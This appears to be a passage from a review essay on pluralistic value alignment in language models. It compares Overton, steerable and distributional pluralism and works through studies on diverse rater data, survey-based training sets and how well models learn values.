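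Sorensen and colleagues tested the distributional form on Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 models, comparing pretrained versions with versions that had further training. Using questions from international surveys, they measured the distance between each model's answers and the public's, with 0 meaning identical. In every comparison, the further-trained version was further from public opinion in the United States, Japan and Germany. Gemma's distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after further training. This fits preference collapse. But a pretrained model could score well because guessing spreads out its answers, so a small distance does not prove that the model has learned what the public thinks.

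### One question, four policies

The example survey on income inequality from Slocum and colleagues shows how the three forms differ. To measure lean and extremity, we can give its four policies hypothetical positions on a scale from 0 (no redistribution) to 10 (as much as possible): tax cuts for the wealthy at 1, education at 5, the minimum wage at 6 and basic income at 9.

| Source of the answers | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cuts | Average position | Average distance from 5 |
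|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5.75 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary preference training | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Overton, equal space for each view | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Overton, only views with at least 12% support | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| Steerable, if all users ask for their own view | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5.75 | 1.55 |
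| Distributional | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5.75 | 1.55 |

Ordinary preference training produces almost total concentration here, but its answers are less extreme than the population's. The Overton model removes the concentration because every user reads about all four policies. But if each policy gets equal space, half of every answer covers the two policies near the ends of the scale, which only a quarter of people support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which would reduce this false balance. But if the developer also sets a minimum level of support at 12%, the tax cuts disappear and the model leans almost a full point towards redistribution. Reading the case for rival policies might bring users closer together, as Fishkin's balanced briefing material seems to do in discussion groups.

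By definition, the distributional model has no lean, concentration or added extremity compared with this population. It must therefore recommend basic income in a quarter of its conversations and tax cuts in another quarter, perhaps without mentioning that most people prefer something else. Two users who ask the same question will get different recommendations 62.5% of the time. If the population consisted of two hostile camps, the model would reproduce them. Sorensen and colleagues think this form suits simulated surveys better than settings such as customer support, where a company needs predictable behaviour.

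The steerable model has the same totals, but each user sees only one policy. Supporters of basic income and supporters of tax cuts each get arguments for their own policy, so the two camps could drift apart as like-minded discussion groups do. If the model also exaggerates the perspectives it adopts, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng found with simulated survey respondents, its answers will be more extreme than its users' views. Steering could also reduce division if users ask for the best case against their own view.

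The definition of steerability also sets no condition on a model's default answers. A model could recommend the minimum wage to everyone who does not request a perspective and still count as fully steerable, so most users might never notice that it can present other views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism should govern how a model converses as well as the range of views it covers. When a user expresses a contested view, the model should not simply mirror it. If the model later changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for good reasons or only to please.

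Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not satisfy all three definitions. In this example, the Overton model presents four policies every time, while the distributional model presents one at a time.

### Four reasons for diverse sources

The simplest argument for diverse data is fair representation. Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits a model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. If a model is trained so heavily towards one outlook that it cannot adopt any other, it is of little use to people who see things differently.

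Fair representation also needs a rule for combining what people want. Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a chosen *jury* separately and then combining their benefits with an explicit formula, such as

*w* = (average of *j*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here *j* is the benefit of an answer to one juror, and α sets how much inequality matters. Suppose one answer is worth 10 to each of 80 jurors and 1 to each of the other 20, while another is worth 7 to everyone. At α = 0 the formula is a plain average, and the first answer scores higher, 8.2 to 7. At α = 1 it is a geometric mean, and the second answer scores higher, 7 to 6.3. As α grows further, the result approaches the benefit to the worst-off juror alone. The same diverse jury can therefore favour either answer, depending on the α somebody chooses. The formula also relies on one juror's 7 meaning the same as another's, which is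 doubtful.

Another argument concerns legitimacy, or who has authority over a model. Gabriel thinks AI systems that operate nationally or internationally may need people's active endorsement. Ratings provide little of this, since a rater who prefers one answer to another has not approved the company's plans for the model. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes variety in a model's outputs from shared authority over how to frame a problem, which categories to use and how people can appeal. A company could recruit raters from a hundred countries and still keep all of that authority.

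Diverse sources may also improve judgement. This argument applies even to questions with a right answer, because like-minded people tend to know the same arguments and overlook the same objections. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, want chatbots to show several personas side by side so that users have to compare their views. They point out that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated measures or expert labels instead of studying real users, so the benefit is still largely a hypothesis. The argument also favours variety in what people know over variety in who they are, since raters from ten countries would add little if they all knew the same arguments.

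The remaining argument is that pluralism protects against shared errors, which are the danger of algorithmic monoculture. The argument also applies within a single model, because if everyone behind the model has the same blind spot, nobody will correct it.

### Many models with different outlooks

*AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) applies the argument about shared errors to whole models. Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that if every system shared the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. Models with different values would act as "firebreaks" and could restrain one another. He wants general-purpose models to develop different moral temperaments through feedback from different users, within the limits of the law. Specialised models would follow their profession's code.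 These codes can conflict; for example, a doctor must admit a mistake, while the doctor's lawyer must advise saying nothing. Lehrer opposes making any single code compulsory for all AI, and he thinks the European Union's AI Act risks doing this.

Lehrer argues from reasons and analogies, and gives no data on whether models with different values make different mistakes or catch each other's. He compares his proposal to the way societies divide power between institutions, and illustrates the danger of uniformity with *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which a machine destroys humanity to make more paperclips. He says today's models are far from uniform because they differ in design, approach to alignment and governance. But Zhang and colleagues found similar values across models, which suggests that having many companies build models does not guarantee a range of outlooks.

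Suppose that ten models each have a 5% chance of a serious moral flaw. If they all share one design, there is a 5% chance that all ten are flawed. If their flaws are independent, that chance falls to about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises from 5% to about 40%. Diversity is therefore a useful firebreak when the danger is that all the models fail together. It makes matters worse when a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, unless the other models can stop it, as Lehrer expects.

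His proposal also differs from pluralism within one model. He praises Magisterium AI, which is trained on Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which draws only on rabbinic sources. Each uses deliberately uniform value data, and the pluralism exists only across the market. In the four-policy example, four models that each supported only one policy, with market shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, would produce the same totals as one distributional model. Users who chose the model they already agreed with would rarely see another view, which could increase division. A single Overton model would show everyone the whole range, but any flaw in it would also affect everyone.

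### Harmful views and mistaken majorities

Some views arguably deserve no representation. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a purely distributional model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. They suggest combining the distributional approach with a test of reasonableness, and they would also disallow some perspectives, such as hate speech, in steerable models. Rawls had a similar limit, since he was concerned with disagreement among *reasonable* people. This solution is sound in principle, but it depends on the test. Requiring a minimum level of support is a poor test because it removes small minorities whether or not their views are harmful. In the example, a 12% threshold excludes the supporters of tax cuts but would admit a hateful view held by 13%.

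Another objection is that a model can match people's opinions and still be wrong. Gabriel agrees that what people believe does not settle what anyone ought to do, and notes that past societies considered serious injustices acceptable. He therefore wants any procedure for choosing principles to allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues have a separate category for *correct* answers, so that a model need not present a false claim as one reasonable view among several. But they count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A diverse panel can expose one group's errors, but the second condition would have counted as correct any moral error that almost everyone once shared.

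Following each user's values closely could make such errors last longer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. People gradually adopt the values that suit current conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards its own, slightly outdated picture of them. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and social influence and chance play no part, their equations imply that people's values end up behind by

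(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. On a scale from −1 to 1, with *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, people without assistants would be 0.1 behind. With an assistant for which α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, they would be 0.5 behind, or 0.14 if it updated ten times as fast. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of how much real assistants hold people back. The model also assumes that some values suit the times better than others, but not that those values are morally right.

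### Who sets the limits, and for whom

Each of the three definitions leaves a choice to the developer: which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to permit, or which population to match. A developer could use these choices to produce almost any lean and still call the model pluralistic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial variety of views hides a single outlook. She also argues that there is no one correct way to implement pluralism, and proposes "value cards" to help people track what kind of pluralism a system has. Publishing the choices would let others criticise them, although someone would still have to make them. Voting does not fully solve the problem either, because people must first agree on who votes and how, which Gabriel admits could lead to an endless regress.

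In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) concludes that no model is simply "aligned". He borrows from economics the idea of a *principal*, someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system's principals can include its developer, its users and other people it affects, and their interests may conflict. The system can fail because its formal goal differs from what its principals want, because they cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some of them at the expense of others. A system that avoids the first two failures can still have the third.

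By this standard, a model that faithfully copies a uniform group of raters is well aligned for those raters but perhaps badly aligned for everyone else. Adding more varied raters changes whom the model serves and may leave some principals worse off. LaCroix sees this as a governance problem, to be handled through institutions that let the people affected contest how developers set goals and evaluate systems. His framework shows where interests conflict but does not by itself determine whose should prevail.

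Safety may require a core of non-negotiable values. In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) observed that papers on pluralism showed little concern with safety. But most pluralists do accept some shared core. Berlin thought that the first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering, and Larmore describes liberal politics as resting on a minimal morality that reasonable people can share. Lehrer keeps firm legal rules against acts such as murder. The dispute is mainly about how much the core should contain. Agreement on it can also be weaker than it appears. The AI ethics codes, for example, endorsed fairness but differed on what it meant. A developer would want nearly unanimous value data on whatever the core contains, so the case for diverse raters applies only to questions outside it.

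## What happens when the data are made more diverse

Outside that core, a developer who wants diverse value data has to decide whose judgements to collect and what to do when they conflict. Several teams have tested these decisions, usually by checking whether the trained model behaves more safely or matches a particular population's judgements more closely.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

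Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of different groups and also compared ways of combining everyone's ratings. Each of the 1,095 participants read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. A small model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to reply as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

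To compare the groups, the researchers used DPO to train seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is consistent with women having rated the same answers as more toxic. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' by a similar amount. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini may also judge emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do.

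The way the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Labels per answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded | 1 | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 1 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Both approaches used the same participants, chatbot answers, five-point scale and training method, but different amounts of training data. The full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting leaves one label for each of 1,761 answers. If raters agreed completely on only 15% of answers, the set limited to those answers has about 260, and its small size may be enough to explain its poor result.

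Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting than keeping every rating, because both leave one label per answer. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, although it erases the record of who disagreed. Three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority. If they rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the researchers' majority-voting rule picks one of those ratings at random, whereas the average rounds to 3. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Their results show that discarding ratings wastes information, but not that a model has to be trained on the disagreement itself.

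The rating scale mattered for a similar reason. A finer scale records how strongly people feel, as well as whether they agree. Training on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a two-point agree-or-disagree scale, so the reduction was 22% larger with the finest scale than with the coarsest. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so it also had less data.

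All of these results concern toxicity, which the researchers wanted to reduce regardless of the raters' values. A model could become much less toxic while representing fewer points of view.

### Survey answers from twenty countries

Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, but social scientists have already surveyed people worldwide about their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned one such survey, the Integrated Values Survey, into training data. The survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, and selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the national population on sex, age and education.

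For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model used the person's demographic details and survey answers to write five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that opposed them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. In one example, an elderly Indian farmer asks whether to keep growing rice during a drought. The preferred reply encourages him to switch crops for his neighbours' sake, and the other tells him to stay true to his heritage. The researchers report roughly 500,000 of these *preference triplets*, although the steps they describe would produce at most 410,000.

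They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries, using DPO. To avoid testing the models on the survey that had supplied the training data, they used GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how strongly a society rewards individual performance. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. Error was the average distance between the model's scores and the country's.

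Training with PLURAL reduced the error by different amounts across countries, from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4–6.3%. Training on Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with jointly drafted answers, helped somewhat for India but not for Brazil. PLURAL reduced the error by 6–7% for two Qwen models, which were tested only on Brazil.

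Much of this improvement was probably not specific to any country. The real countries' profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, but the five trained models ended only 0.089 points apart, about 18% of that distance. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the Indian model must have moved at least 0.361 points. If its distance from the other models was typical, a model trained on another country's answers would have been at most about 1.03 points from India's profile, which is at least three-quarters of the improvement. Something the training sets shared, such as their style of argument, may have caused most of the change.

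Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this compression and attribute it to the training method, because ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies preserved 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. One possible reason is that the formula for preference training exaggerates majorities. If 60% of people in one country and 80% in another prefer the same answer, DPO at the setting used here (β = 0.1) pushes both models' preference for that answer above 98%, and the difference between the countries nearly disappears. Soft Preference Learning, which limits that push, might preserve more of the difference. Training may also have stopped well before the models learned all they could from the data.

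The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They picked the PLURAL model over the original 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. They picked it over the model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

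These percentages probably overstate the difference users would notice, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. The recruitment platform had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there.

Faithful data can also contain views a developer would not want a model to promote. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the pipeline generated arguments for that view. Training barely changed the models' positions on gender equality, perhaps because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change.

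### Training on the whole spread of answers

PLURAL trains each model towards a country's average. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the full range of a population's answers. For example, one survey question asks Americans how much priority the government should give to spending on education. In the survey, 53.8% call it a top priority, 34.0% call it important but not a top priority, 8.2% call it a lower priority, and 3.9% are against it. Jo trained the model to give each option a probability equal to its share of the answers.

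On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 means a perfect match. More than half of this gain required no knowledge of what people think about any particular question. When Jo only raised the untrained model's temperature, which spread its answers more evenly, the distance fell to 0.17.

Jo also trained the model on one subject at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination brought the model closer to public opinion. The gains were largest between related subjects, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. The effects of one-sided fine-tuning spread across subjects in a similar way, but here the effect was helpful. Some of the improvement may again come from a general tendency to distribute answers more evenly, which would help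 on any subject where opinion is divided.

The improvement did not carry over to conversation. Jo collected 100 free-text replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no clear difference between the original and trained models' replies. A model can therefore learn to choose option B as often as the public does without expressing a wider range of opinions to its users. The trained model also scored lower on most subjects in a general knowledge test, perhaps because it had learned to spread its choices even when only one was right.

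A second experiment used open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books. Training reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and those of 100 people by only 7 percentage points on new questions. It also made the model cut off about a third of its short stories and tell the first half of a joke without the punchline. These failures come from one very small model, so they may not generalise to larger ones.

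### Keeping sources apart

Another approach is to keep the sources separate. In *Modular Pluralism*, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, several small *community models* each represent part of the population, and a larger model combines their outputs. Jo explains that the system matches a population by giving each community model a weight, such as Democrats' or Republicans' share of the public. The larger model can also summarise all the communities' views or follow the one that suits a user, so the same system can provide all three forms of pluralism.

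An invented example shows what separation can and cannot protect. Suppose that 60% of people belong to a community in which 70% prefer answer A, and the rest belong to one in which 40% prefer it. A developer uses ordinary preference training with β = 0.1 and even reference odds:

| | First community | Second community | Overall share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| One model trained on everyone's ratings | | | 96% |
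| Two community models, weighted by population | 99.98% | 1.7% | 61% |

Together, the two community models match the public much more closely than the pooled model does. But they are almost completely opposed to each other, although the communities overlap a great deal. A user who asked for one community's view would get an exaggerated version of it. Jo objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. In this example, the overall figure looks good even though neither model represents its community well.

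*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) models each annotator's judgements separately. It uses 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity. A standard language classifier makes the same prediction about a tweet for every annotator. The researchers added a layer that adjusts the prediction for each annotator, which raised the average score for predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The gains were largest for purity and authority, on which the annotators disagreed a lot, and smallest for fairness.

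Some improvement was expected, because a single prediction can't match two people who disagree, but its size shows that much of the disagreement is consistent enough to learn. Not all of that disagreement is moral. Ren and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the model, replacing what it had learned about each annotator with a count of how often that person used each label, and this version did about as well. Some annotators may just be quicker than others to decide that a tweet has no moral content.

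When the researchers averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the detailed model matched the group's combined labels less well than the standard classifier did. Many annotators had never labelled the same tweets, so the model had to predict how they would judge tweets they had not labelled. Even when a model learns each person's view, researchers still need a good way to combine those views.

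A model built for one person needs a lot of data from that person. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to steer an existing model with a few examples and no further training. A user's profile sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of six moral concerns. The model is given five similar cases that people have already scored, then scores each candidate reply on each concern. A simple formula, rather than the model, then picks the reply whose scores are closest to the profile, which limits the influence of the model's own preferences.

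With a small Llama model, this method picked the right reply for 58.1% of moral questions, compared with 55.1% when the researchers described the profile in the prompt. Random choice would be right about half the time. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the score rose only to 58.9%. On a second task, where the profile covered qualities such as helpfulness, complexity and length, the small model scored 59.0% and the larger one 68.4%. At least in this test, the larger model was much better at following preferences about an answer's quality and style, but hardly better at following moral ones.

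Written principles can also come from many people. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on rules that had broad support across groups with different opinions. This model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than a model trained on the company's own principles, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics.

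This gives the public more say over what the model should value than rating finished answers does. But selecting the rules most groups support also removes the subjects they disagree on, so a diverse public can still produce fairly homogeneous value data. Ali and colleagues criticise constitutional methods more generally for fixing the principles in advance, which bypasses human disagreement. Rules chosen for their broad support also give little guidance on contested questions, which is the main weakness of Gabriel's overlapping consensus.

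### Whether demographic groups stand in for values

Most of these projects look for diversity by recruiting people of different nationalities, ages or political views, but people within a demographic group often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity was about as low among women, among men, among White raters and among Black raters as it was among liberals and among conservatives, with scores of 0.35 to 0.44 out of 1. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the benefit of using information about annotators came from learning how individuals behave, not from patterns shared by a demographic group.

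From a person's answers to the values survey, Agarwal and colleagues could identify which of five countries the person came from 89% of the time, against 20% by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that people's choices between chatbot answers hardly differed by country. Both findings can be true, because a statistical program can combine small differences on dozens of questions, even if each question alone reveals little about a person. The two studies also covered different countries and asked about different things. Individuals may not share the values they associate with their country. One Japanese evaluator of PLURAL, for example, wrote that Japanese society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

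Recruiting by demographic group can still help find people who disagree, even if demographics predict individual views poorly, but only if the groups take part. In Ali and colleagues' sample, 54% of participants were liberal or fairly liberal and 19% were conservative or fairly conservative. A developer who wants political diversity would do better to ask people about their politics, or about the issues themselves, than to rely on balancing age and gender.

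### Whether models can write diverse data

PLURAL uses language models to write its dilemmas and replies, and their output may reflect the same narrow outlook that the data are meant to correct. To test this, the researchers took about 1,300 characters connected with India from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters, and ran them through the same pipeline. With equal amounts of data, the invented characters reduced the error for India by 7.0% and the real survey answers by 18.1%. The real answers evidently added something that was missing from the models' depictions of Indian people.

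The generated text also kept much of the survey's variety. The researchers could identify a respondent's country from the replies alone 78% of the time. Among respondents with similar backgrounds and values, only 3.3% of the compared question pairs were very alike. In a manual check of 50 triplets, 98% reflected the respondent's actual answers, although the models sometimes gave Malaysian characters Western names and once put a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. But these checks only cover content, and the style of argument may vary much less than the opinions because three models wrote everything in English under the same instructions.

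Synthetic tests can make the benefits look larger than they are. *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started from the preferences of the people in PRISM. GPT-4o wrote questions for each person, each with one answer that suited their preferences and one that did not. After fine-tuning on this material, Llama-2's score for matching users' preferences rose from 44% to over 99%. The test used the same kind of GPT-4o material, and the model that judged each reply could see the suitable answer, so the higher score mainly reflects that Llama-2 had learned what such answers look like. The preferences are also more about qualities such as fluency, creativity and factuality than about moral values.

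National results from this test should be read with particular care. GPT-4o matched the preferences of Brazilian users only 5.6% of the time, and Liang and colleagues treat this as a sign that it adapts badly to some cultures. But PRISM has only one participant from Brazil, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) uses even less information about people. The method starts with a set of contrasting synthetic replies and labels them for each population according to whether a national benchmark is positive or negative. A country that leans slightly one way would therefore get the same labels as one that leans strongly that way, and the labels wouldn't show any disagreement within a country. The paper distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce these labels from its agreement with real people, and reports that the latter is still unresolved.

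### Values or surface style

Diverse data also help only if models learn the values in them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests whether a model that sees a person's choices learns the value behind them or a superficial feature that happens to accompany it. In one case, a user always prefers AI tools that avoid harm and adapt to the user over tools that correct past errors and behave the same way every time. The test then swaps the superficial features, and the model has to predict whether the same user would choose a tool that avoids harm but behaves the same way every time, or one that corrects past errors but adapts to the user.

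Across nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, predictions followed the underlying value only 30% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models systematically followed the superficial feature. Showing them 40 choices instead of 5 made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Instructing them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate varied by value, reaching 51% when the user's preferred value was tradition.

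The test is deliberately harsh. Both explanations fit the user's earlier choices perfectly, so a model that follows the superficial feature has not made a logical error. The researchers checked that people could recognise the values in the options but did not give people the main test, so nobody knows whether humans would reach 50%. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on thousands of comparisons might give different results.

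Even so, the result suggests a practical risk in collecting data from different groups. If religious raters in a dataset mostly choose warm, informal answers and secular raters mostly choose formal ones, a model trained to serve religious users might learn to be warm and informal while giving the same secular advice. Developers can reduce this risk by offering each view in several styles, so that style no longer predicts which answer a rater will choose. PLURAL partly does this, because the same models write both the preferred and the rejected reply. Economics experiments by Graham and colleagues give another reason to vary style: the same arguments affected extremity differently in academic prose than in a chatbot's friendly tone.

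### Extremity and division

None of these experiments shows that diverse data make a model less extreme or less divided, and most could not have detected such a change. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness. Toxic answers are often extreme, but polite answers can be too. The GLOBE test compares averages, so a model that scored 1 on half the dilemmas and 7 on the other half would perfectly match a country whose score was 4. Jo's measure comes closest to detecting the change, because it compares the whole spread of answers and takes into account how far apart they are on the scale. The improvement on this measure is good evidence that training on the full spread of answers can bring a model closer to public opinion on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show whether the model had been too extreme or too moderate before.

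Like Ali and colleagues' study, the newer ones do not make the comparison the claim requires, between uniform and mixed sources. Agarwal and colleagues trained each model on respondents from a single country. Jo trained only on the full spread of opinion, and did not train a second model on just the majority's answers.

A researcher could run much of that missing test with PLURAL's data by selecting 100 respondents with similar answers and 100 with very different ones, then training one model on each group with the same number of triplets. But the instructions for writing the replies were to "take sides" and to give a strong argument for the respondent's position, so the preferred reply may be forceful even when the respondent's opinion was mild. Both models might become more extreme for that reason alone. The researcher would first have to rewrite the replies so that their strength matched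 that of the original survey answers.
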